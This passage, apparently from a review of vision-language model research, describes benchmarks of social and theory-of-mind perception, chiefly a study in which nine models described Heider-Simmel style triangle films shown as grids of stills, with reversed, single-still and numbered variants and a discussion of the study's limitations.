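Some newer benchmarks do depend on what the model sees. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents 14,024 questions about 1,208 short clips, mostly of young children with adults. The annotators worked without sound, so their answers rely on visible behaviour. Models did substantially worse when given only the text of the questions.

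The questions cover the setting, then people's behaviour, then how people respond to one another. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 88.5% on the setting, above the human score of 82.1%. But it scored well below humans on whether people were attending to the same thing (62.0% against 93.2%) and on how they responded to one another (65.8% against 86.5%). A model that misses what a child is looking at may well misjudge why an adult reacts, so some of the errors on the response questions could be failures to see.

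*EgoToM* (2025) also found that pictures helped. Models inferred the goals, beliefs and next actions of a person wearing a camera more accurately from a few frames than from a few lines of human narration. But pictures do not help every model on every task. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a test of how models exchange nonverbal signals, changing or removing the visual input made almost no difference to one small model, and removing it improved another's signals.

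### Intentions without faces or words

A test with moving triangles avoids many of these clues. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and most described the shapes as having social goals. Later psychologists made short silent films in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks another. In comparison films, one triangle chases or follows another, or both drift at random.

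The nine models that did the Director Task with blocks in August 2026 also described 12 of these films, four of each type. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* presented each film as a single image of 16 numbered stills in a 4 × 4 grid. The models had to say what happened in the animation, and the prompt did not mention thoughts or intentions. Three other models then scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the film's script.

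The models averaged 2.31 for intention on the films with coaxing, mocking or tricking, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. Every model scored below the adult average, from 1.0 for Grok 4.3 to 3.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For fit, the models averaged 0.94, compared with 1.7 for the adults.

### Reversed, single and numbered frames

The models may have seen the movements but not recognised them as coaxing, or they may have missed the movements. The researchers gave four of the models two altered versions of the images. One reversed the order of the stills but kept the numbers 1 to 16 in place. The other showed only one still from the middle of the film. The table gives the average intention scores.

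| Images | Coaxing, mocking or tricking | Chasing or following | Random drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 stills in order | 2.65 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| 16 stills in reverse | 2.56 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| One still | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.48 |

Reversing the order of the stills hardly changed the scores. A film of coaxing may still look purposeful in reverse, so the intention scores alone are not conclusive. But a triangle that leaves an enclosure in one film would seem to enter it when the order is reversed, so an accurate description should fit the script less well. The score for fit also stayed almost the same (1.08 forwards and 1.06 in reverse), which suggests that the models were not following the order of events closely.

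The models did benefit from seeing 16 stills rather than one. The difference between the first and last columns was about 1.7 points with the 16 stills in either order, but only 0.5 with a single still. The models could apparently use the triangles' positions to tell social films from random ones without working out which position came first.

Models also show this weakness on tasks that do not involve intentions. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that models can answer many questions about videos even when the frames are shuffled or reversed. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames barely affected how well models recognised emotions, but greatly reduced the scores of specialised vision systems. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) found that expectations about how events usually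 unfold can bias a model towards describing a reversed video as if it ran forwards.

The researchers numbered the stills to make their order clear. With the numbers, five of the nine models gave their highest intention scores to the films of coaxing, mocking and tricking, lower scores to the chases and the lowest to random drifting. None did so when the stills were on a plain grid. The researchers think the five had done worse on the plain grid because they had trouble working out the order of the stills.

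The change was small. Eight of the nine models had missed the expected ranking on the plain grid only because two types of film tied, so a shift of half a point could produce it. The average for the films with coaxing, mocking or tricking rose only from 2.25 to 2.31, and in two of the five models the ranking changed because scores for the other films fell. Numbering the stills might also help by showing that the image contains one pair of triangles at 16 moments, not 16 separate pairs. That would explain why numbering helped even though reversing the stills did not matter.

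### Comparing stills with film

The films last about 20 seconds, so the stills are more than a second apart. A quick nudge or a moment of hesitation can fall between two stills, and a model can't recover it by reasoning. The adults who averaged 4.3 had watched the films. Nobody has reported how people would score with the grids, and they might do much worse too.

The researchers compared the grid with real video for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three films. Its intention scores with the grid and with the video differed by about 0.7 points on average. If the grid always lowered the score by that much, it would account for about a third of the gap between the nine models and the adults, but three films are too few to show whether it does.

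The other samples are also small. Each average for the main type of film comes from four films, and the four models described the reversed and single stills only once each. The scoring is a smaller concern. The three judges came within half a point of the expected scores on all 14 examples from the original studies, so scoring error alone is unlikely to explain a two-point gap. But the judges knew which type of film each description was about, as the original human raters did, and no human scored the models' own descriptions.

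A model may also recognise the coaxing but describe only the movements, because it was asked what happened. Asking what the large triangle wants would test this. Researchers could also give the model a written account of the movements that doesn't mention thoughts or intentions. If it then recognises the coaxing, its low score with the grid probably came from failing to see how the triangles moved.
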